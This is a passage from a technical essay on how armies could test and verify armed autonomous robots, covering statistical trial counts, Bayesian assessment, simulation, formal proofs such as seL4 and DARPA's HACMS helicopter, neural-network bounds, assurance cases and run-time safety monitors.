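Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that people were citing their argument to defend certification without any statistical demonstration. They thought that if nobody could show that a system met its target, officials should say so, and then either not use the system or openly accept a higher risk. They also said they had not set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* is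 more sceptical of statistical claims about software, but notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing while recognising how hard it is to show ultra-high reliability this way.

The 1993 results are less of an obstacle for armed robots than they may appear. The one-in-a-billion target came from civil aviation, where a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives about a 10 per cent chance of one catastrophic failure among 1,000 aircraft in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements, because sophisticated equipment also protects its users from the enemy. Running 30,000 trials would be expensive but possible for an army, and making those trials resemble a war would be harder.

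### Adding earlier evidence

The trial-count formula doesn't account for anything engineers knew before the test, and it doesn't give the probability that a robot meets the standard. Suppose an army tests 100 designs, of which one is perfect and 99 err slightly more than once in 10,000 encounters. About five of the 99 will pass along with the perfect one, so roughly five in six of the designs that pass don't meet the standard.

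Bayesian methods start with a probability that the robot is reliable and update it after each trial. A convenient starting assumption can decide the result, especially when there are no failures to correct it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a cautious version for self-driving cars. Assessors state only what they can justify, such as being 80 per cent sure that the failure rate is below some level, and the method then finds the least favourable assumptions consistent with that statement.

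Assessors applying the method to the armed robot might start out 80 per cent sure that it errs no more than once in 100,000 encounters. In the least favourable case, the robot errs exactly that often if they are right, and just over once in 10,000 encounters if they are wrong. The odds that it meets the one-in-10,000 standard therefore start at 4 to 1. Each failure-free trial multiplies these odds by 0.99999 ÷ 0.9999, or about 1.00009. After about 17,300 trials without a failure, the odds reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent.

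Starting at 90 per cent confidence would cut the requirement to about 8,300 trials, while starting at 50 per cent would raise it to about 32,700, more than the ordinary formula requires. At 95 per cent, the assessors would need no trials. An army in a hurry therefore has a strong incentive to choose an optimistic starting figure. If the assessors started at 80 per cent when the evidence justified only 50, their 17,300 trials would support 83 per cent confidence rather than 95.

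Zhao and colleagues suggested that the starting figure could come from simulation, from checks on simple safety systems, or from the record of similar products, though that record is likely to be short for a new weapon. If a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, someone who had no prior opinion of it should put the chance of success in the next at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), according to a formula that Littlewood and Strigini used in 1993. Eight successes in eight projects would justify a figure of 90 per cent, but few companies have built eight comparable armed robots.

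The method also assumes that the probability of failure stays constant and that trials are independent. Zhao and colleagues accepted that neither assumption is strictly true of cars on public roads, but thought them a reasonable approximation in many cases. Both are much less plausible in war.

### Why real trials prove less

A failure rate is an average over the operational profile. Suppose a robot errs in one encounter in 100,000 on open roads and one in 1,000 in crowded markets. If 1 per cent of its encounters are in markets, its overall rate is about one in 50,000. If 20 per cent are, the rate is about one in 4,800. The same robot meets the one-in-10,000 standard in the first case but not in the second.

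One response is to report a range of failure rates. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper about groups of language-model agents, divides tasks into types, estimates a failure probability for each and includes the uncertainty about their mix in the final claim. For this robot, an army that expected anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent of encounters to be in markets could claim only a failure rate between one in 50,000 and one in 4,800. The range narrows as records of actual use accumulate, but an army needs the claim before it goes to war.

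The enemy can then change the mix of situations the robot faces. Fighters who notice that it makes mistakes in markets have a reason to move there, and decoys and jamming create situations that were not in the trials. If the enemy can always choose to fight in a market, the relevant error rate is the market rate of one in 1,000, whatever the robot's average.

Evidence from one setting can support a claim about another, but much less strongly. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In its example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios counted as about 120 summer ones, and only if assessors were 90 per cent sure that summer was no more dangerous than winter. An army moving a robot from a test range to a battlefield would usually have to assume that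 the battlefield was more dangerous.

Trials also resemble one another too much to be fully independent. Suppose testers run 100 encounters a day with the same actors, weather and script, and the robot gets either all of a day's encounters right or all of them wrong. Then 30,000 encounters amount to only 300 independent trials, enough to support a claim of one failure in 100 but not one in 10,000. That is the extreme case, but Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call independence "only approximate, at best" even for successive decisions by one car. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the cautious Bayesian method to trials that may be correlated, so assessors can see how much their claim depends on independence.

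Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who know only that a classifier failed, and not how, can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously. An armed robot can fail either by attacking someone it should have spared, which may kill a civilian, or by not attacking when it should have, which may lead to a soldier's death. A log that recorded only "wrong decision" would not show which had happened.

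Each software update also weakens the earlier evidence. If engineers correct a fault during the trials, the earlier trials tested a different program. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad correction can add a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the program. An army that ran 100 trials a day and updated the software every month would finish about 3,000 trials of each version, enough to support a claim of one failure in 1,000. The army could count some of the earlier trials if it had good reason to think the new version was no worse. That is easier to argue for a one-line correction than for a retrained neural network. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues left software updates to future work.

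### Simulation and the search for failures

Simulation can run far more trials than a test range can. A range that stages 20 encounters a day would need about four years to reach 29,956, while a thousand computers, each simulating one encounter a minute, would finish in half an hour. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and simulated more than 10 billion.

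Simulators also let testers search for failures. A search program can vary the light, the smoke, the number of bystanders and the position of a weapon in a scenario, keep the versions that nearly caused a mistake, and vary those further. This is closer to what an enemy would do than random testing is. The Marines who hid from a detector under a cardboard box were also looking for ways to make it fail, but without a computer. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, wrote that such adversarial testing would be especially important for the military, where rare but catastrophic failures are harder to avoid than in commercial use.

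Combinatorial testing is a more systematic way to choose scenarios. Each test sets many factors at once, so it covers many pairs. With 20 components, eight well-chosen tests can cover every on-off combination of every pair. A few tests can therefore find failures caused by two factors acting together, though they may miss failures that require three.

None of these searches gives a failure rate by itself. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out that testers can cover every scenario on their list and still not know how often the vehicle will crash. They also warn against judging a test by the number of faults it finds. Littlewood and Strigini reported that in a study of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing many of these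 "5,000-year bugs" could improve safety less than removing one fault that causes a failure every five years. This may not hold in war, because an enemy who discovers a 5,000-year bug can trigger it repeatedly.

Testers can combine the two approaches if they know how common each kind of scenario is. Suppose a search reveals that the robot wrongly attacks in one in 50 encounters at dusk with jamming and a crowd. If one encounter in 1,000 has all three conditions, this weakness adds one wrongful attack per 50,000 encounters to the overall rate. But this calculation still depends on the operational profile, which is unknown.

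The simulator also needs testing. Testers usually run the same scenarios in the simulator and on the range and compare the results. If 300 matched scenarios all agree, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that simulator and range results would differ in no more than about 1 per cent of such scenarios. But 1 per cent is 100 times the failure rate the army wants to rule out. To show by this method alone that the simulator misses a failure in fewer than one in 10,000 scenarios, testers would need about 30,000 live trials, and the simulator was meant to avoid the need for so many.

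Running more simulations does not correct an error in the simulator, such as a wrong model of smoke. Engineers can look for such errors by checking the simulator in parts. They can compare its camera images and braking distances with real ones, and the robot's confidence scores in simulation with its scores in the real world. A difference in scores can reveal a problem long before the robot makes a wrong decision. However, Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that rigorous ways to measure a simulator's fidelity, and to convert it into a measure of risk, were still lacking.

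Tests on physical robots can reveal mistakes that simulation misses. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for catching space debris that appeared to meet some of its requirements in simulation, until tests on real hardware revealed its limitations. Faster simulation makes testing depend more on the program that checks the robot's decisions, as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011. In a simulated street, that program identifies civilians by the labels a programmer gave each figure, so its assessment of the robot is only as accurate as those labels.

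### Judging how a robot decides

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation that advises the US government, has argued that counting successes and failures will never be enough for complex autonomous systems. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that there are too many combinations of inputs, memories, missions and possible actions for testers to try even a representative sample.

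Sparrow and colleagues' stronger argument is that testers probably would not know how often each situation occurs, "even in the absence of an adversary", so they could not draw a random sample. Their argument from the number of combinations is weaker, because a random sample supports the same claim however many encounters are possible.

They proposed examining how the robot reaches its decisions as well as what it does, and divided decision-making into perceiving, reasoning and selecting an action. Suppose a robot fires at a man holding a drill. It may have mistaken the drill for a rifle, recognised the drill but wrongly concluded that the man was a fighter, or judged both the object and the man's status correctly but selected an action that its orders did not allow. Each error needs a different repair, and a test that records only the shot cannot distinguish between them. Sparrow and colleagues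 cited an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, where investigators had to establish whether the cause was a hardware failure, a software defect or a deliberate design choice.

Internal records can also make each trial more informative. A robot that holds its fire because its estimate is 89 per cent and its threshold is 90 has barely passed the trial, while one whose estimate is 3 per cent has passed comfortably. A count of failures doesn't distinguish between the two results, but testers with a record of the estimates could see that the first robot is likely to fail soon.

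Building the instruments is difficult. Haugh and colleagues noted that a full record of a neural network's internal state is too complicated for people to understand, while a short summary may leave out what mattered. If the robot produces explanations of its decisions, testers have to check those too. Small robots may also lack the space and power for the extra equipment. Simple automatic functions, such as anti-lock brakes, do not need these instruments because they compare a few measurements with fixed limits.

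For what testing cannot show, Sparrow and colleagues recommended an assurance argument, a structured case that combines test results, analysis and other evidence. They compared it to the Pentagon's approval of explosives, in which analysts show that the chance of a catastrophic accident is below one in a million or one in ten million, although nobody could run enough tests to demonstrate it. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because explosives follow well-understood physics and nobody has an equally good theory of when a neural network will mistake a drill for a rifle.

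### The first-generation problem

An army that has tested its robot as well as it can must eventually decide whether to use it among people. Lin and colleagues called this the first-generation problem. Makers of ordinary software release a product, learn from its failures and correct the next version, but with an armed robot, the failures that reveal the risk may kill people. Lin and colleagues wrote that deploying robots without any idea of the risk to civilians would be unjustifiable, yet that the first deaths might be needed to measure that risk.

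As a remedy, they proposed testing the robot in stages, starting in artificial surroundings without people and moving to harder and more realistic tests, with possible contact with civilians only at the end. They thought an army could acceptably deploy the robot once extensive testing indicated that its mistakes were, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's. They did not expect testing to remove every fault, and said that any robot would sometimes make terrible mistakes in the confusion of war.

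Testing a robot in stages is sensible because it reveals the crudest faults where they do the least harm. But tests without people cannot show how the robot treats people, so this remains unknown until the last stage. Testers can use dummies and actors, but these will not behave exactly like frightened civilians.

Lin and colleagues also discussed first deploying robots in "kill boxes", areas of heavy fighting where commanders presume that civilians have fled. Deployment there could show that a robot can navigate, survive and hit targets, but it would show almost nothing about whether the robot can tell civilians from fighters. A robot that shot at everyone would score nearly as well as one that could tell them apart.

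### Measuring the soldier

One advantage of using the typical soldier as the standard is that it may be low enough to test. Littlewood and Strigini similarly noted in 1993 that, in surgery, a moderately reliable robot could reduce risk where people often fail. If soldiers wrongly attacked someone in one encounter in 1,000, 2,995 failure-free trials could show that a robot was better. If the soldiers' rate were one in 100,000, about 300,000 trials would be needed.

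An army therefore has to know how often its soldiers wrongly shoot people, but its records are a poor guide. Investigations may identify some wrongful shootings, but armies seldom have reason to count the encounters in which a soldier correctly held fire. In a hypothetical example, an army records 50 wrongful shootings at checkpoints in a year. Its soldiers' error rate is one in 10,000 encounters if they met 500,000 people, but one in 100,000 if they met five million. Any unreported wrongful shootings would make the true rate higher.

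To measure an error rate of one in 10,000 directly, to within a fifth and with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would need to watch nearly a million encounters, enough to observe about 96 errors. Researchers on self-driving cars face the same difficulty, although road accidents are much better recorded than wartime ones. *SceML* (2021) cites an estimate that a car would have to drive almost 8 billion kilometres to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that it fails less often than human drivers.

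Researchers could instead put soldiers and robots through the same staged scenarios, with the scenarios hard enough to produce frequent mistakes. That would give a fair comparison on those scenarios with far fewer trials. But the soldiers would know that nobody was trying to kill them, so the exercise would probably understate the errors they make from fear and exhaustion. It would also understate the robots' errors if the people playing the enemy did not try to deceive them as a real enemy would.

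The army would also have to decide which soldier to compare the robot with. A rested sentry with a thermal camera makes different mistakes from an exhausted conscript in a night attack, and the robot may be replacing either. The comparison needs to count both firing on the wrong target and failing to fire on the right one, because a robot that never fired would have a perfect score on the first measure. Average error rates would also conceal common-mode failures, in which identical robots all fail in the same way.

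Perhaps the most informative test would be to run the robot's software on real patrols with its weapon disconnected and record when it would have fired. The robot would face the same people in the same streets as the soldiers beside it, so the trial would use the real operational profile and measure both error rates together. Judging the robot's decisions would still be hard. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar problem with cars that brake automatically, where a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, and analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. If the robot would have fired at a man whom the soldiers let pass, someone would have to find out whether he was a fighter, and by then he would probably have gone.

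## Proving software correct

Trials can cover only a sample of the situations a robot could meet. Formal verification is mathematical proof that software, or a model of it, satisfies a precisely stated property, and one proof can cover every possible input.

The method needs a specification of the property and a proof that the code, or a model of it, meets that specification. *seL4*, a journal article about a verified operating-system kernel, gives an example. A program takes two whole numbers, x and y, and calculates x ÷ y if x is smaller than y, and y ÷ x otherwise. A tester who tries x = 4 with y = 2, and then x = 8 with y = 16, runs every line and sees no error. But the program divides by zero when x is 0 and y is −1, or when x is −1 and y is 0.

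Anyone trying to prove that the program never divides by zero would discover this, because the proof would fail. The proof succeeds if the specification assumes that both numbers are positive. When x is smaller than y, the program divides by y, which is positive, and otherwise it divides by x, which is also positive. This short argument covers more pairs of numbers than anyone could test. Because it relies on that assumption, some other part of the program must now keep out zero and negative numbers.

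### Model checking and theorem proving

Suppose an armed robot must never send the release signal, which fires its weapon, while the safety switch is on. Its program starts in a mode called "waiting". When an order to fire arrives, the program checks the switch and, if the safety is off, moves to a mode called "cleared". It then sends the signal and goes back to waiting. The operator can turn the safety on or off at any moment.

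A model checker is a tool that explores every state a model can reach. This model has four states, because the safety is on or off and the program is waiting or cleared. The tool tries every possible action in each state. If an action breaks the rule, the tool prints the steps that led to it, which engineers call a counterexample:

| Step | Event | Safety | Program's mode afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
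| 1 | The robot starts | off | waiting |
| 2 | An order arrives and the program checks the switch | off | cleared |
| 3 | The operator turns the safety on | on | cleared |
| 4 | The program sends the release signal | on | waiting |

The gap between the check and the signal might last a few thousandths of a second, so testers could easily miss it. Engineers can correct the design by making the program return to "waiting" whenever someone turns the safety on. The model checker then finds no way for the program to be cleared while the safety is on.

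Model checking is largely automatic, but the number of states grows quickly. Thirty more on-off settings would turn the four states into about 4.3 billion. Modern tools greatly reduce the problem by treating large groups of states together, but they do not remove it.

Theorem proving uses an argument instead of a search. For the corrected design, an engineer would look for an invariant, a statement that stays true while the program runs. A suitable one is "whenever the program is cleared, the safety is off". It is true at the start because the program is waiting. The program becomes cleared only if the safety is off, and it goes back to waiting when the safety is turned on or the robot fires. No action can make the invariant false, and the program fires only when cleared, so it never fires with the safety on. The argument still works if the robot has a thousand other settings, as long as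 none of them affects the switch or the mode.

Software called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof that a program is correct. Finding the right invariants for the proof has usually required an expert, and for a large program it is most of the work.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the memory and processor time of every other program, so a fault in it can damage anything on the computer. A microkernel contains only the functions that cannot run outside the kernel.

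The seL4 team wrote one specification of what the kernel does and a second, more detailed one of how it does it. The team then proved that the detailed version does only what the first allows, and that the C code does only what the detailed version allows. Some figures come from *seL4* and others from Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page by the research group that built the kernel:

| seL4 at the first complete proof, 2009 | |
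|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines, with proof for 7,500 |
| Assembly code | 600 lines, without proof |
| Proof | about 200,000 lines |
| Labour on the proof | about 20 person-years |
| Labour on the whole project | about 25 person-years |

That is about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of code. The 20 person-years included time spent on research and new tools, and the team thought a similar kernel would need only about six. By 2015 the proofs had grown to about 500,000 lines as the team added features and proved more properties.

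Testing and early use had revealed 16 bugs in the C code, and verification revealed another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or let in an attacker. Proving the detailed specification against the first one had already led to about 500 changes, roughly half of them to correct design mistakes.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware worked correctly. Later proofs also covered the compiled program on one type of processor, so users no longer had to trust the compiler on that processor.

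The most useful later result for robots is a proof that, under a suitable access policy, programs running on seL4 can change only the data the policy allows them to change. A fault in the camera software could then not directly damage the weapon controller's memory.

### The helicopter and the hostile test team

DARPA tried these methods on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. It hired professional hackers as a "red team" to attack two aircraft: a hobby quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. The red team easily took over both in their original form. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that taking over the helicopter took less than an hour. The attackers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

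Engineers then rebuilt the software in stages. They first ran the helicopter's existing mission software inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This step alone added no security. Next they split the software into compartments with limited communication between them, and then rewrote the most important compartments. Boeing's engineers did most of this work, with help from the researchers.

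Mathematical proof covered only part of the result:

| Part of the helicopter's software | Main evidence or protection |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel on the mission computer | Proof that it follows its specification and isolates other programs |
| Rules for which ground station may give which orders | Model checking of the design |
| Communications, encryption and mission management | A programming language, Ivory, that rules out most memory errors but does not guarantee correct results |
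| Network software | Careful programming in ordinary C |
| Camera software | None of its own; isolation inside a virtual machine |
| Flight computer | Partial rewrite in Ivory; an unverified commercial operating system; no direct contact with the outside world |

The quadcopter's engineers went further, rewriting all the flight-control software in Ivory and using a verified operating system on the flight computer as well.

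The red team had the designs and source code for the rebuilt helicopter but failed to break into it in six weeks. DARPA then gave the attackers control of the camera compartment, and they could not break out of it. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission by itself, with a safety pilot aboard, while rogue camera software and an infected USB stick attacked its systems. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account of the project, reports that the attacks compromised some subsystems but never the safety of the flight.

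The attackers could not leave the camera compartment, as the isolation proof implied. Their failure does not prove that no attack exists, but this was an unusually hard test. The red team's final report described the aircraft as resilient against "most forms of attack". DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) reports that later attempts, including a public challenge at the DEF CON hacking conference, also failed.

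*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the link between the proofs and the security of the whole aircraft was still informal, and that the proof about how the system sets itself up when it starts applied to a model, not to the code. DARPA therefore overstates the result when it describes the attackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their compartment.

The project also left out several dangers that matter in war, including radio jamming. Cofer and colleagues assumed that every order from an authorised user was legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft, because they did not want to restrict what a commander could do. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that HACMS therefore did not cover harmless-looking commands that make a drone fail.

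A hacked camera would be more dangerous on an armed robot than it was on the helicopter. The worst it could do on the helicopter was send wrong data to the mission software, which checked the data before using it. A robot that finds its targets by camera could aim a missile at the wrong vehicle because of wrong data, and isolation does not prevent this if the data looks plausible.

The HACMS air project cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks and funded several further programmes. One of these programmes, SafeDocs, produced verified versions of parsers, the routines that read incoming files and messages. DARPA estimates that about 80 per cent of the vulnerabilities in a large public catalogue involve parsing.

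Another successor, PROVERS, aims to let ordinary engineers design software that is easy to verify, and to reduce the work of repairing proofs when the code changes. In an early demonstration, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its unmodified software for coordinating several drones in a virtual machine on seL4. The drones completed a simulated surveillance mission using real onboard hardware. seL4 isolated the autonomy software and controlled its inputs and outputs, as it had with the helicopter's camera, but nobody had proved that the autonomy software made good decisions.

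### Proofs written by AI

Proving 7,500 lines of code correct took twenty person-years, which explains why armies have verified so little software. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would change this. Language models' tendency to invent things matters less when they write proofs, because a small, reliable checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again.

Early results on seL4 were mixed. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) described a fairly small model trained to prove theorems from the project, which proved 52 per cent of 660. The previous best was 27 per cent, on a different selection of theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) described a seL4 theorem that experts had proved in three steps but general language models could not prove, even after several rounds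 of error messages. Proving half the theorems automatically saves labour, but people still have to prove the rest before the kernel is verified.

By October 2026, AI could verify software on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its Claude models, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), about 900 times the length of the 2009 seL4 proof. They apply to compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

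For most of the libraries, the property proved was much narrower than seL4's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, for inputs under 64 megabytes and on a model of one type of computer. A library that has passed could still give a wrong answer, such as a map reader that never crashes but puts a house on the wrong street.

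Other work is removing further assumptions. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), a security company describes a proof, made with AI models and human experts, that covers a whole compiled Linux program as it runs on the most common type of desktop processor.

The proof checker itself can contain faults. In August 2026 the developers of Lean, a popular proof assistant, published two accounts of errors in its checker. AI agents had become very good at finding such errors. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response, which lets users recheck a proof with four additional checkers, including one that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close supervision. This is a form of N-version programming, and Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason not to assume that the checkers fail independently. But a shared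 fault is much less likely here than among the student programs in that experiment, because one checker has been proved consistent and another runs the same method through a different compiler.

When proofs are easy to produce, the specification becomes the main source of error. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the hard part is now choosing the right properties, models and assumptions. If one AI model writes the specification, the code and the proof, all three may contain the same misreading of an officer's request, and the proof checker will accept the result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), written for mathematicians, advises running some tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

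### Bounding a neural network

A trained neural network is also a program, and engineers can prove some of its properties. They usually try to prove that its output stays within certain limits for every input in a given region.

Suppose a toy network with one input, x, calculates a = 2x − 0.5 and b = x − 0.3, and its score for "tank" is a − b. Engineers want to prove that the score stays above 0.05 whenever x is between 0.4 and 0.6. Over that range, a lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The score is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, which is too low to prove the property. But this bound is too pessimistic, because it combines the smallest a with the largest b, which occur at opposite ends of the range.

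Engineers can get a better bound by splitting the range in two. For x between 0.4 and 0.5, the score is at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and for x between 0.5 and 0.6, it is at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Both are above 0.05, so the property holds everywhere in the range.

Splitting input ranges takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 regions, while doing the same for 1,000 pixels gives a number of regions with 302 digits. Tools for image networks therefore mostly divide the problem in other ways, such as by whether a particular neuron is active, and calculate tighter bounds so that they need fewer divisions.

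The standard early test was ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. It used 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University proved, for example, that one network would always advise a strong right turn when another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. Some of the proofs took hours, and the researchers also found counterexamples to some other properties.

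By 2025 the leading tools could verify some image classifiers with millions of weights, though usually only for very small changes to one image at a time. Developers have also begun to verify networks inside complete robots. Farrell and colleagues describe one from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Its developers verified the networks that label its sonar images and some aspects of how those networks work with the vehicle's controls.

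For images, the most common property is stability, meaning that small changes to a picture do not change its label. Stability is a useful defence against the attack described earlier, in which changing every pixel by 1 per cent could raise a simple network's total by at most 10. If the total for a picture of a lorry is 12 below the level needed for "tank", this limit proves that no attack of that size can succeed.

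But stability does not show that the label was right. The classifier that mistook a combine harvester for a tank might give the same wrong answer for every picture within 1 per cent of the original, and engineers could prove that it does. The proof also would not cover a picture taken after the harvester turned slightly or drove into shadow, because many pixels would change by far more than 1 per cent.

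ACAS Xu was easier to verify than image-recognition software because its inputs had a physical meaning. Engineers could write "the other aircraft is close and on the left" as limits on a few numbers, but they can't write "the picture shows a tank" as limits on pixels, so they have no way to state the property they most want to prove.

### What a proof leaves out

The Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado in 2003 shows what can happen when a specification is wrong. The system's criteria for a missile were too broad, and its software classified the aircraft as one. A proof that the software met those criteria might well have succeeded, and the crew would still have seen a missile on the screen.

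A proof can also rest on a wrong assumption. Suppose engineers had verified the Patriot's clock calculation before the Gulf War on the assumption that no battery would run for more than eight hours at a time. The proof would have been valid, because the error was still tolerable after eight hours, but it would not have applied to the battery at Dhahran, which had been running for much longer. The proof would still have been useful, because the engineers would have had to write down the eight-hour limit. Someone could then have put it in the crews' instructions or had the software display a warning.

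Proofs about software also depend on assumptions about hardware and sensors. The proof that the robot never fires with its safety on assumes that the safety switch reports its position correctly, but a corroded contact could make it report "off" when it is on. Haugh and colleagues give the example of proving that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is rotating. Such a proof would rely on a sensor that detects the rotation, and would not cover a sheared pin like the one the South African army blamed for the deaths at Lohatlha. Engineers can add monitors that check some of these assumptions while the robot operates.

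Legal properties are the hardest to specify. Engineers can prove that a robot never fires unless its perception software has labelled the target "combatant". This proof is useful, but it doesn't show that the label is correct. Nobody has defined "combatant" in terms of what cameras and microphones measure. The law also protects a fighter who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and requires commanders to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage. Lawyers disagree about such judgements even when they have all the facts.

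Changes to the code can invalidate a proof, too. One small feature took the seL4 team a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. Another change, to less than 5 per cent of the code, broke so many invariants that it required about one person-year of new proof. AI should make such repairs much less work, though someone still has to decide whether the old specification suits the new system.

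### Combining proofs with other evidence

No proof covers a whole armed robot, so engineers have to combine proofs with other evidence in an assurance case, the kind of argument that Sparrow and colleagues recommended. An assurance case starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that someone can inspect.

Cofer and colleagues built a structured argument, called an assurance case, that an aircraft carries out only unmodified commands from its ground station. It depends on two smaller claims, that the encryption works and that every command passes through the decryption software before anything acts on it. Their tool checked the second claim by tracing the connections in the design, and repeated the check automatically whenever the design changed.

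*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. The robot slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops to await recovery when it passes a higher one. One model checker verifies that the robot's design follows such rules, and another calculates the probabilities of different mission outcomes. When these probabilities change, a program rewrites the affected part of the assurance case. Engineers still have to link the first model checker's results to the assurance case by hand.

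An assurance case for an armed robot might claim that it makes a wrongful attack in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. A proof could help show that the robot never fires with its safety on, and engineering tests could help show that the switch works. Evidence about mistaken identity would have to come mainly from trials, and the army would need orders and training to keep the robot in places like the trial sites.

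Proving control software correct does little to reduce wrongful attacks when most of them have other causes. Suppose perception errors cause 500 wrongful attacks per million encounters, and faults in the control software cause another 10. Proving the control software perfect would reduce the total from 510 to 500, or by about 2 per cent. The proof would be more valuable if an enemy could trigger the software faults at will, because the rate of 10 per million would no longer apply.

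Assurance cases can mislead when the people writing them set out to confirm that a system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review in 2009 found that the assurance case for the aircraft's safety was full of errors and had missed the danger. Automatic tools can keep the links between claims and evidence up to date, but they will not find a hazard that nobody has included.

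## Limiting the robot while it operates

An assurance case covers only foreseen hazards. A limit enforced while the robot is running can also help with unforeseen ones, because the robot can brake at a boundary without anyone knowing why it was heading there. In run-time assurance, a simple, trusted monitor overrides a complex controller when the controller is about to break a safety limit.

### The Simplex architecture

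A common form of run-time assurance, the Simplex architecture, has four parts. The main controller is complex software, such as a neural network that steers a patrol robot. The backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking. A monitor repeatedly measures the robot's position and speed, and a switching rule determines which controller's commands reach the motors.

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller early enough for the backup to work. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. The monitor should therefore let a command through only if the backup controller could still keep the robot within its limits afterwards.

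Suppose a patrol robot must not cross a line on a road. It approaches at 5 metres per second, its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, and 0.3 seconds pass between a measurement and the moment the brakes take hold. To stop, it needs

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 5 × 0.3 + 25 ÷ 4 = 7.75 metres.

The main controller can stay in charge while the robot is more than 7.75 metres away, but the brakes must take over before the distance falls below that. At 10 metres per second, the robot would need 28 metres to stop. The monitor only has to check the latest command against the stopping distance. It does not need to predict whether the main controller would have turned the robot at the last moment.

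The guarantee holds only if the numbers in the formula are correct. If mud halves the braking to 1 metre per second every second, a robot that starts the stopping process 7.75 metres from the line will cross it at about 3.5 metres per second. Engineers can assume the worst ground the robot might meet and start the process at 14 metres, but the robot will then often brake earlier than it needs to on dry roads. They also have to add a margin for errors in the robot's measured position.

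The backup controller also needs a safe state to put the robot in. A ground vehicle can usually stop, though that may be a poor choice under fire. An aeroplane has to keep flying, perhaps in a circle over an area known to be clear.

Designers must also choose when the main controller gets control back. If it does so as soon as the danger has passed, it may drive the robot at the line again, and the robot will lurch as control switches back and forth. A "latched" design keeps the backup in charge until a further condition is met, such as a person having checked the robot. Other designs avoid the abrupt switch by using a filter that changes the main controller's command only as much as safety requires. With the same brakes and no delay, such a filter would let the robot travel at up to 4 metres per second when it was 4 metres from the line.

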